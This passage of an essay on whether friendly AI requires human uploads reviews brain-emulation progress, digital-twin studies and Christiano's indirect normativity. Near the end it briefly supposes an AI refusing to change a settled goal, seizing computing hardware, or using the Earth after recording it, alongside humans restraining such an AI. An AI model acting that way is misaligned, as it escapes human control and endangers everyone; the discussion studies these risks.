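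Whole brain emulation depends on *scale separation*, which means that details below some level don't matter. Computers have this property because a program's behaviour depends on ones and zeros, not on the path of each electron, so an emulator can ignore the electrons. Turbulent water lacks it, since small eddies keep altering large ones. If brains are like turbulent water in this respect, emulating them is probably infeasible.

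The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules at level 1 down to quantum physics at level 11. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two suspected the first emulations would need level 8 or 9, where the model tracks the states of protein complexes. The table gives the 2008 estimates for a human brain running at normal speed.

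| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | When a $1 million computer would be fast enough (2008 forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When neurons fire, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 to 2042 |
| 5 | Also voltages and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 1,000,000 | 2044 to 2087 |

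The earlier year in each pair applies if prices keep falling as fast as they had for supercomputers, and the later year applies if they follow the slower trend for ordinary computers. The first date has passed without such a machine. In 2025 one of the most capable graphics chips, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, had 288 gigabytes of memory, so holding a level 4 human brain would take about 28,000 of them and cost far more than $1 million.

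Sandberg and Bostrom expected computing power and money for scanning facilities to be the most likely causes of delay. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and concluded that the worst shortage is of data, especially about how living neurons behave. Nobody has recorded every neuron of any animal at once. Researchers have come closest with young zebrafish, where they can image about 80% of the brain, but usually too slowly to catch each electrical pulse, or *spike*. In the roundworm, they can record about half the neurons.

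### From the roundworm to the mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons. White and colleagues published a map of the connections between them in 1986, after some fifteen years of tracing neurons through printed images with coloured pens and piecing together results from several worms. Other teams have since mapped about ten individual worms, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been building a digital worm since 2011. By late 2025 nobody had produced a digital worm that did everything a real worm does.

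One of the better attempts is BAAIWorm, from 2024, which models 136 of the worm's neurons and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real worm does. Its builders could not get the properties of the synapses from the map, so they adjusted them until the model's activity resembled recordings from living worms. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could predict activity about 20 time steps (roughly 15 to 20 seconds) ahead. The team's results suggest that predicting 180 steps would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

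Emulation of the fruit fly has been more successful. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it. Philip Shiu, who later co-wrote the 2025 review, and his colleagues turned the map into a working simulation. They used the likely neurotransmitter of each neuron to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, and gave every synapse the same strength. They set that strength so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate. They fitted no other parameter, and the model got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming.

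In mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments. The largest is a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, whose map the MICrONS consortium published in 2025. It makes up about 0.2% of the brain and contains some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, so the dataset combines wiring and activity from the same animal, which is very rare. By January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. A similar piece of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully corrected the tracing of 104 of them.

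Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $7 billion, and the roughly 86 billion of a human would cost $8.6 trillion, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and correcting the tracing by hand another $7–21 billion. Tracing software now makes far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that correcting the tracing of a cubic millimetre of brain now costs about as much as imaging it.

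*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that faithful emulations of brains with under a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, are increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human brain simulation as "likely a few decades away". The institute employs one of the review's authors, and people who work on emulation may be more hopeful about it than other neuroscientists.

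### Why the wiring is not enough

A small example shows what a wiring diagram leaves out. Suppose neuron C receives ten synapses from neuron A and five from neuron B, and fires if its total input reaches some threshold.

- If every synapse adds 1 and the threshold is 12, C fires only when A and B are both active.
- If every synapse adds 1 and the threshold is 8, C fires whenever A is active, whatever B does.
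- If the threshold is 8 but B's synapses subtract 1, C fires when A is active and B is not.

All three circuits have the same diagram. To tell them apart, researchers have to know the threshold and the sign and strength of each synapse. In a real brain, these also change with experience. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells clearly but reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties.

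Neurons also influence cells they do not touch. In one experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not follow the routes expected from the wiring, partly because neurons release *neuropeptides*, small signalling molecules that can drift to distant cells. Worms also do not need identical wiring to behave normally, since as many as 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

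Fitting a model to recordings leaves some doubt, because different combinations of strengths and thresholds can produce the same overall activity. Critics made this objection to the Blue Brain Project, which simulated 4.2 million detailed neurons of rat cortex but inferred their connections from statistical rules. This resembles the cake example, where several accounts of the woman fit everything she does. But here a researcher can distinguish the three circuits by silencing B and seeing what happens to C.

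Shiu's fly model is good evidence that wiring alone can sometimes predict a lot. But his team tested it mainly on two well-studied circuits, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It also leaves out most of the chemistry that changes what a fly wants. A hungry fly often prefers cooler places, while a well-fed one prefers warmth. Proteins in a male's semen make a female temporarily unreceptive to mating and lead her to lay more eggs. In both cases the fly's preferences change a good deal, presumably with little change in its wiring.

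### What a copy must get right to keep its owner's values

Research on brain emulation gives a different view of Premise 5, that sufficiently accurate models are in effect uploads. Sandberg and Bostrom grade emulations by what they preserve. A *species-generic* emulation behaves and learns like a typical human being. An *individual* emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that person's brain activity more than anyone else's. In the limiting case, people who know the person well cannot tell the emulation's answers from the person's own.

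None of these standards covers values. An individual emulation could remember the woman's childhood and play chess as she did, but have lost some of her sympathy for strangers, and it would still resemble her more than it resembled anyone else. The loss might not show in conversation either, since the copy would remember what she used to say about strangers. An upload that passes the usual tests may therefore be a poor model of the person's values, the only thing Friendly AI needs it to model.

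The details most important to values may also be among the hardest to capture. If Byrnes is right that compassion and spite originate in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the copy must reproduce those regions well. These regions work partly through hormones and neuropeptides, which current brain models mostly omit. The mouse brain contains several hundred neuropeptides, but researchers have sensors to track only about seven of them in a living animal, including oxytocin.

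CEV depends on what people would want after long reflection, so the copy would also have to learn from years of experience much as the original would have. If its synapses strengthened a little too easily, it might give all the right answers on its first day but drift away from the original over the next ten years. Researchers can't yet check for such drift even in animals, because their recordings of large populations of neurons last minutes or hours.

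On the other hand, a model of someone's values could probably leave out much of the brain's detail. About 52 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement but also does other things. The proportion is similar in humans. If a rough version of the cerebellum were good enough for modelling values, the builders could simplify about three-quarters of the neurons. The result might still give an AI the judgements it needs, though it would be no use to someone hoping to live on as an upload.

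A defender of premise 5 can reply that a simplified model will fail in unfamiliar situations. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, and a simulation if it matches only the behaviour. They imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, this model would probably invent one, while an emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. A powerful AI would create many situations that no diary covers, which is a reason for it to use an emulation.

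The reply shows that the model needs some of the right causes, but not that it needs all of them. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that a higher-level model needs less data and computing power but more understanding. Someone who knew how brains form values could model that process directly, without modeling individual neurons. Without this knowledge, people would have to copy every neuron. Premise 5 is therefore most plausible while neuroscience is immature, and it weakens as neuroscientists learn which details matter.

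Engineers could first test their methods on animals, by training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the copy had kept the training. With a person they would have less to compare, because the scan would have destroyed the original brain. The person could answer a thousand moral questions before the scan, and the copy could answer them afterwards. But if a fault in the copy affected one moral question in a thousand, a random set of a thousand questions would miss it about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Even if the testers did find a changed answer, they might dismiss it as an ordinary change of mind.

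Chalmers (2014) describes a gradual alternative in *Mind Uploading*. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and moves on to the next. If every imitation were perfect, the person would behave exactly as before, and her friends could check this during the process. Nobody can build such devices, and small imperfections might add up without her noticing, because the devices would also replace the neurons she would use to notice them. Chalmers is unsure whether a person would survive destructive uploading, in which the scan destroys the original brain. Friendly AI does not require an answer, because a copy with the same values would be just as informative even if it were a different person.

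### If powerful AI arrives first

Forecasts have long placed human emulation in the middle of the century or later. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it should be possible before 2050 if level 5 was detailed enough. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) combined uncertain estimates of computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts that chance at about 50% and cites the 2008 roadmap, although the 2064 date seems to come from the 2014 model.

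Many people expect powerful non-human AI well before then, as several LessWrong commenters did in 2010. Its builders can use any design that works, while brain emulation requires copying one particular evolved design without knowing which details matter.

If powerful AI arrives before uploading and Friendly AI is uploading-hard, the first powerful AI will not be friendly, because nobody will have the uploads that friendliness requires. Someone who thinks emulation has a 10% chance of arriving first can then give a friendly first AI at most a 10% chance, and less after allowing for the work that remains after uploading. The alternative is for everyone to delay powerful AI until uploading is possible, which could take decades. If uploading is only one of several routes to Friendly AI, its late arrival matters much less, because builders can take another route.

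*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* distinguishes two ways emulations might be used. They might reduce the risks while people are first developing superintelligent AI, or serve much later as a "ground-truth" for human values. Uploads that arrive after superintelligence can still provide that ground truth if the AI is willing to wait for them and to change its goal when they come. An AI that already has a settled goal of its own would have no reason to wait or to change its goal.

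AI is already speeding up the neuroscience, most obviously by tracing neurons. This helps emulation arrive first only if AI speeds up emulation more than it speeds up AI development. That seems unlikely for much of the work, because AI developers can run most of their experiments on computers, while neuroscientists have to keep animals alive, prepare tissue and wait for microscopes. Physical limits may also prevent anyone from recording every neuron in a living mammal. Software could get around some of these obstacles. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend training it on flies and fish to predict what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then applying what it learns to larger brains.

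A much more capable AI might do all the remaining neuroscience itself, as Yudkowsky intended for CEV, but people would have to control it until the research had given it a friendly goal. That period would be longer if Friendly AI were as hard as uploading. People might have to restrain the AI for years if it had to understand and copy human brains, rather than for months if it could learn enough from conversation and ordinary records.

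In 2023 David Dalrymple (known online as davidad) proposed a plan that he thought might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion that followed doubted that anyone could run uploads in time to affect the arrival of superintelligent AI. He first claimed that a brain has over a thousand times as many synapses as a large language model has weights, then accepted a correction to 100–200 times (180–320 trillion synapses against 1.7 trillion weights). He also thought an upload would need a convincing body and surroundings to stay sane. Another participant pointed out that people with severe paralysis and little bodily sensation stay sane and can communicate, even if they are unhappy.

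Their larger disagreement was about whether to copy the brain's machinery or work out what it computes. The second participant suspected that the brain often uses dozens of neurons and hundreds of synapses to perform one simple mathematical operation, because single neurons are bad at it. A computer could perform it directly. On this view, comparing synapses to weights greatly overstates the computing power a human mind needs, and engineers who understood the brain's algorithms could write an efficient version from scratch.

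The sceptic answered that nobody can safely remove such machinery without understanding it in great detail, which would probably require the scans and then a long period of study. He thought people might even need a superhuman AI to finish that study. And the more the engineers simplified, the more the result would be a non-human AI inspired by biology rather than an upload.

That last point is a serious difficulty for any attempt to win the race with uploads, because someone who learns the brain's algorithms can use them to build a new mind long before anyone can copy an existing one. The new mind doesn't need a particular person's memories, habits or affections. Funding faster emulation could therefore hasten a brain-like AI that doesn't have any person's values. The risk is smaller for a programme focused on scanning, since a wiring diagram reveals little about how the brain learns, but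 for the same reason scanning alone will not produce an upload.

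## Models of many real people built from interviews and choices

Builders who cannot copy anyone's brain can still model people from interviews and records of their choices. These models cost far less than uploads and are clearly not uploads. If they predict people's judgements well enough to guide an AI, then premise 5 (that sufficiently accurate models are in effect uploads) is false. The need for models of many real people (premise 4) would also be much easier to meet.

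### Whose values count

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to cover everyone alive. He thought builders who extrapolated only themselves, or only people they admired, would in effect be taking over the world by proxy. As a test of fairness, he asked what rule the builders would want an al-Qaeda team to follow if that team were about to finish first. They would presumably want it to extrapolate all of humanity, so they should do the same. He also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. Those who know their wishes will count have less reason to sabotage the project or race to build their own AI.

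One LessWrong contributor would start with the living winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes instead. Scientists may be able to scan one brain in detail long before anyone can afford to scan seven billion, and many people would refuse. The builders might upend world politics to collect the scans, only for the AI to find too little agreement and shut itself down. A small group of similar people would contradict each other less. The contributor rejected the al-Qaeda test and was content to judge that al-Qaeda's favourites would be worse than humanity as a whole and Nobel laureates better. But every team thinks well of its own favourites, so Yudkowsky wanted a rule that doesn't depend on the team's opinion of them.

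Commenters pointed out that Nobel Prizes do not reward good character, and that similar people with large egos may share the same faults. Choosing people by lottery would also avoid scanning everyone, and it would not favour anybody.

Other participants in these discussions would extrapolate only the builders' wishes. They argued that decent builders care about everyone else, so the result would respect other people's wishes anyway. Someone who also preferred a small group pointed out that choosing the builders is no safer if their extrapolated wishes match humanity's. It could be safer only if humanity's extrapolated wishes contained something the builders find repugnant, and then the rest of humanity would have good reason to object. The builders can reply that even if a perfect procedure gave the same result for both groups, a flawed one might work better on a few people who can be studied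 closely. That is a reason to begin with a few people, but not to give them the final say.

If everyone's values were nearly the same, a model of almost any person would do. One participant guessed that tens of percent of the world's population reject the principle of leaving others alone, because they want to impose their religion or keep women or minorities subjugated. Nobody knows how much of this rejection would remain after extrapolation. If most of it remained, the AI would find few wishes that everybody shares. Another participant expected the shared wishes to include little more than better health, optional death, tastier food and a house for everyone.

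How much agreement the AI requires matters as much as which people are chosen. If it requires too much, a small minority who think death is good for people can block life-extending medicine, and if it requires too little, 99% of people can agree to kill the other 1%. The builders have to set the level themselves. Choosing a single person doesn't avoid the problem, because her own wishes will conflict, as the dieter's did over the cake.

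### What a random sample would miss

Suppose the builders choose *n* people by lottery and find that a proportion *p* of them hold some view. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For a view held by half of a sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points. The formula does not include population size, so 1,000 people represent the world about as well as they would represent one country.

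A sample of 1,000 people would probably miss rare views. A group that makes up one in 100,000 of the world's eight billion people has 80,000 members, but the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes none of them is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99%. The builders would need about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Whether the omission matters depends on how the AI combines people's values. If each person gets one vote, 80,000 people barely affect the total. If the AI adds up how much each person gains or loses, they can change the result only when they have far more at stake than everyone else. If a plan benefits everyone else by 1 unit each, members of the group would have to lose almost 100,000 units each to outweigh that benefit. This is conceivable if the others gain a slightly shorter queue and the group lose their lives. If any group can veto what it finds intolerable,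 leaving out a single group could make the AI go ahead with a plan it should have rejected. CEV is closer to this last rule, because blocking a plan takes less agreement than approving one.

However, the interests of a group can count even if the sample contains none of its members. Suppose 80,000 people hold a mountain sacred and the AI plans to quarry it. Many people in the sample would object to the quarry if they knew the mountain was sacred to others. The AI has to learn that it is sacred, which may take a few conversations but not a detailed model of every worshipper. A small sample is inadequate mainly for values that outsiders neither share nor respect.

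Real samples are also less random than the formula assumes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 members of a panel of randomly selected US adults, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. The response rate was 3% after accounting for people who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. The margin of error covers chance variation in who was selected, but not differences between people who answer surveys and people who don't. Volunteers for a scan that destroys the brain would be a much less representative sample.

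### Predicting a person's answers from an interview

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a language model can imitate particular people. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on current issues. The participants also took a personality test, played five economic games for real money, and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on politics, religion, family and similar subjects. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers first analysed the data with GPT-4o, but the figures below come from a later revision that uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

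The model received some information about each person and predicted answers it had not seen. The table compares its predictions with two benchmarks: the same typical answer for everyone, and each person's own answers two weeks later. The last column shows errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Correlation with personality scores | Average error in the games |
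|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common or average answer | 59.3% | – | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts such as age, gender and race | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

On the survey, the typical answer falls 20.2 points short of people's own consistency. The interview and the other survey answers together close 13.5 points of that gap, about two-thirds. That is a large gain from little material, since the transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Sometimes a participant had already answered a survey question while talking about something else. Other times the model could infer the answer, for example that a full-time student probably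 has no supervisor at work.

Park and colleagues also tried decision trees, a standard statistical method that predicts an answer by applying a series of simple tests to the other data. After training on other people's answers to the same questions, the trees reached 72.6%, almost exactly the language model's score. A set of decision trees is not an upload, so premise 5 is false at this level of accuracy, and its defenders must have a higher level in mind.

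Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. At that rate, paying 300,000 people would cost $18 million, and paying everyone alive would cost $480 billion, about an eighteenth of the estimated cost of mapping one human brain. So if interviews are enough, the need to model many people adds fairly little to the difficulty of Friendly AI, but if uploads are necessary, that need may put CEV out of reach for a very long time.

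The games show a risk in relying on interviews. In one of them, a player decides how much money to share with another person. Predicting the average choice for everyone worked about as well as any of the simulations, so knowing a person's life story did not help. The simulations tended to choose more like a rational player maximising earnings than the real people did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. If a woman describes herself as generous and then keeps the money, the builders could predict both perfectly and still not know whether her description or her choice shows what she values.

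Simulations can also misrepresent a population even when each one is fairly accurate. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among the real participants but 0.38 among the simulations based on interviews and surveys, so the simulated population was more neatly divided into left and right. An AI that looked for shared wishes among these simulations could overlook agreement between left and right.

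Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### Familiar questions and new ones

Researchers often call a model of a particular person a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building them. In four sessions totaling about two and a half hours, 2,058 US adults answered 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. The researchers gave most of each person's answers to a version of GPT-4.1 and had it predict the rest, which came from well-known experiments and a study of shopping decisions. The twins were 71.7% accurate. Random guessing scored 59.2%, and people who repeated the tasks about two weeks after the previous session scored 81.7%.

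The twins' score was 88% of the people's own score. Toubia and colleagues cite a similar figure, 85%, from the 2024 version of the interview study. These ratios sound better than they are, because random guessing would get 72% on the same measure in Toubia and colleagues' data. The twins closed 56% of the gap between guessing and people's own consistency.

The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects. One question described a vaccine with a 5% risk of death, for a flu that kills 10% of the people it affects. About 45% of the people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Another experiment tested whether seeing a high or low number first would influence people's estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The number had no effect on the twins, because 98.8% of them gave the correct answer, 54.

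Several of the same researchers then ran a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They registered the outcomes in advance, and many of the questions had never been published. They measured accuracy as one minus the average error, with error expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833.

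On this measure the twins scored 0.748. Models given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, a difference that could be due to chance. A model given no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Nearly all of the twins' advantage over guessing therefore came from the language model's predictions about people in general.

The twins were better than the demographic models at telling people apart. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might answer 3 for both. Their twins might answer 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. Across all outcomes, the correlation between people and their twins was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of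 the variation between people.

Group averages were not very accurate either. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues estimate is roughly as accurate as asking ten real people. Building more twins would not help much, because averaging does not remove a bias they all share. The twins' answers were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than those of the people they represented, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. An AI that learned human values from models like these could overestimate how comfortable people are with AI.

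Twins were also more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Builders could therefore include everyone, as Yudkowsky wanted, and still model some people badly. In the interview study, adding interviews and surveys shrank the gaps by education and income until they were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. So this unfairness may be easier to correct than the twins' weak predictions of how individuals differ.

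A newer language model may be part of the reason the interview simulations did so much better than these twins, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no improvement over GPT-4.1. The questions are a more likely explanation. The General Social Survey asks about lasting attitudes, such as whether someone supports abortion, which her religion and politics largely predict. Her reaction to an unfamiliar article, by contrast, depends on much that she never mentioned. The survey is also among the most widely used in social science, so a language model's training data probably includes a great deal about how people answer it.

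Peng and colleagues have more direct evidence that familiarity matters. People tend to stick with the default option. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic experiment, but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. They may have been reproducing the published result rather than the tendency itself.

Opinion polls show a similar pattern. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system of simulated respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Their employer, the polling firm Verasight, has a commercial interest in real respondents, but the result agrees with the academic studies.

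Group-level predictions can still be quite good without models of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, built without interviews, that predicts how demographic groups answer survey questions. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of its predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% when the national result was used for every group. The system is accurate largely because groups within a country answer alike, so a prediction can be close to the truth for most people while containing almost nothing about what sets any of them apart.

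The same thing happens with personality. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's questionnaire answers from text those people had written. Many models had low average errors because they stayed near the typical answer, so they were inaccurate for people with unusually high or low scores. This might be tolerable in an AI that acts on common wishes, but it would be much more serious in one that has to protect people with uncommon values.

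### Predicting choices and producing them

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, published in *Nature* in 2025, tried to model human choice in general, whereas a digital twin starts from facts about one person. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices, wrote the experiments out as text, and trained the language model Llama to predict each choice. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a person's next choice from the experiment's instructions and everything the person has done in it so far.

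The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for specialised psychology models. (These are geometric averages calculated from the paper's log-likelihoods.) Centaur also did well on variations of its training tasks. Its training included no experiment with exactly three slot machines to choose from, but on one of these it reached 66%, compared with 38% for the specialised model. The researchers also kept logic problems out of its training. On these, it assigned a probability of 19% to people's actual answers, which was better than Llama's 15% but still a weak prediction.

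Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a player makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches only once, when the better machine stops paying. A model that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be right 98 times out of 99. If the same model plays by itself, it will never switch, because it doesn't capture her reason for switching.

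Centaur has a milder form of this fault. When Namazova and colleagues let it play alone, it kept choosing the old machine in some runs after the odds had reversed. Llama without the extra training behaved more like a learner, although it was worse at predicting. For this task, the researchers compared both models with a simple learning algorithm, not with people. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration in their own simulations of the same game. On a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made far more errors than people and did worse than a specialised model.

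This distinction matters a great deal for CEV. To extrapolate what someone would want after years of thought, a model has to continue with no human choices to correct it. If each step has a 99% chance of matching her reflection, and mistakes are never undone, the model has only a 13% chance of still matching it after 200 steps. Errors may matter less in real reflection, since people often reach the same conclusion by different routes. But builders can't infer much about where a model will end up from how well it predicts the next choice.

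Centaur also bears on whether an accurate model has to work like a mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition, because it contains no account of the mechanisms that produce people's choices, and the same method could fit almost any data with statistical regularities, human or not. If that is right, a model can predict people well without resembling a copy of them, contrary to premise 5. A defender of the premise can reply that Centaur predicts well only while it is given a real person's choices, and that it fails on its own because it lacks her mechanisms.

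### Judgements about situations nobody has faced

A question can be new to a model but ordinary for people. Participants in the 19 new studies could easily say whether they would share an article, so the researchers had real answers to compare with the model's predictions. An AI with an open-ended goal would also need judgements on matters that nobody has faced, such as whether two people may merge their memories, and researchers have no such answers for those. As *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out, existing tests mainly establish how well twins predict answers that researchers have held back, or reproduce known patterns of behaviour.

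CEV depends on what a person would want on reflection, while her consistency over two weeks concerns only the answers she gives now, so even a perfect score on such tests would measure the wrong thing for CEV. Some of the people who refused the vaccine may have misunderstood the odds. Others may believe, even after careful thought, that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Nearly all the twins accepted the vaccine, whatever their originals had said, so the answer probably came from the language model and not from anything in the person. This is a reason to doubt that the twins had done the extra thinking for their originals, though Toubia and colleagues raise the possibility of regarding twins as "improved" humans. Researchers could check by explaining the arguments to everyone who refused, waiting to see who changed her mind, and finding out whether the twins had predicted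 which people would.

Surveys that have followed the same people for decades might provide a harder test. Researchers could model each person from their early answers alone, then predict what they later thought of inventions that did not exist when they gave those answers. The language model would have to be trained only on texts from no later than the early answers, because later texts could reveal how public opinion turned out. Accurate predictions would show that a model can apply someone's values to circumstances she had not imagined, but not quite that it can extrapolate her volition, because people also change their minds through fashion, pressure and fatigue.

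It is also unclear whether better predictions would require anything like an upload. Some of the error comes from making poor use of information the builders already have. In the interview study, a smaller language model scored 69.0% on the General Social Survey when given the interviews and other survey answers. After training on how other participants had answered, it scored 75.2% from the same material. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) does call every digital twin a "lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person, and a defender of premise 5 could say that only a brain scan will recover the missing information.

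The games give the defender better evidence. Training reduced the average error in them only to 0.24, and the model achieved this by giving the same answer for nearly everyone. What people say about themselves may not include what determines how they act when generosity costs them money. Park and colleagues suggest adding records of behavior, such as everyday computer use. That would be an intrusive amount of data, but far less than a brain scan.

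## Letting simulated people define the goal

An AI could not determine from a perfect simulation of the dieter alone whether eating the cake was a lapse or a change of mind. But it could let the simulated man think it over for as long as he liked, then adopt his answer. Some researchers propose defining the AI's whole goal this way. They accept that this requires something close to an upload, and they rely on the upload to do the philosophical work that nobody has finished. If this succeeded, premise 6 (that uploads would suffice for making an AI friendly) would be nearly true, because nobody would need a theory that separates people's values from their mistakes.

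### A goal defined by one person's verdict

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote the most precise early version of this idea in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for indirect specification. Christiano didn't think he had an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, his was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't lead to obviously terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

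Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in one line. The value of a possible world *w* is

*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

To make this usable by a machine, someone has to define "I" and "reflection" mathematically. Christiano's approach takes three steps:

1. Record a long string of data that a person produces.
2. Define the programs most likely to have produced that string.
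3. Put the simulated person in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and a very long time to think, and define the goal as whatever she finally outputs.

A volunteer might spend a year at a computer that logs everything on her screen and every key she presses. Many programs could reproduce the log. The second step ranks them with the simplicity rule that Armstrong and Mindermann criticised, so a program 20 bits longer than another is treated as about a million times less likely. The hope is that the likeliest programs reproduce her typing because they work through problems as she does, and so would also answer messages she has never seen as she would. In the third step, those messages describe her new surroundings, which might be a quiet room, a library and a computer of unlimited speed.

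This definition doesn't require a brain scanner, because the log is enough to identify the program without anyone writing it out. The builders could finish the definition decades before anyone can upload a person. That matters for the claim that friendliness is uploading-hard, because the goal refers to something like an upload but doesn't require the builders to make one.

The AI may not have to make one either. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but infeasible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that roughly one number in 9 × 10²⁹ in that range is prime. An AI could similarly estimate the volunteer's verdict without simulating her for centuries. It could be almost certain that she would not want everybody dead, even if it was very unsure what she would conclude about merging memories.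 It could then protect people while it worked on the harder questions. One defender on LessWrong found it odd to suppose that a powerful AI could not make such estimates when people can guess what they will think tomorrow.

The plan's reliance on the AI's estimates is a weakness, however. Christiano later acknowledged that an AI might become able to acquire power before it could reason about such an abstract definition. It might also decide that estimates were not good enough and seize as much computing hardware as it could to work out the verdict properly. In one discussion, a supporter of such plans suggested that the goal should refer to the state of the Earth at a recent moment, so that the AI would have a reason to record the planet before using it for something else. This would preserve information about people without keeping them alive.

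The verdict itself could be bad. Somebody who spends centuries in an artificial environment might go mad or fall for an attractive but empty vision of the future, and if she has company, she might give in to social pressure. One critic argued that the verdict cannot be what "human values" means, because we can already describe these failures from outside, and anyone who calls a verdict mistaken is using some other standard. The example of Fred and the potted plant raised the same difficulty for CEV. Here the designers of the room and the library face it, since some rooms will produce better verdicts than others.

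The volunteer also has to be intelligent enough for the task, and one questioner asked how anyone could be confident that a reasonably intelligent person is above the threshold. But the volunteer may not have to answer every question herself. Designing a better procedure, or a Friendly AI, and naming that as the goal would be enough.

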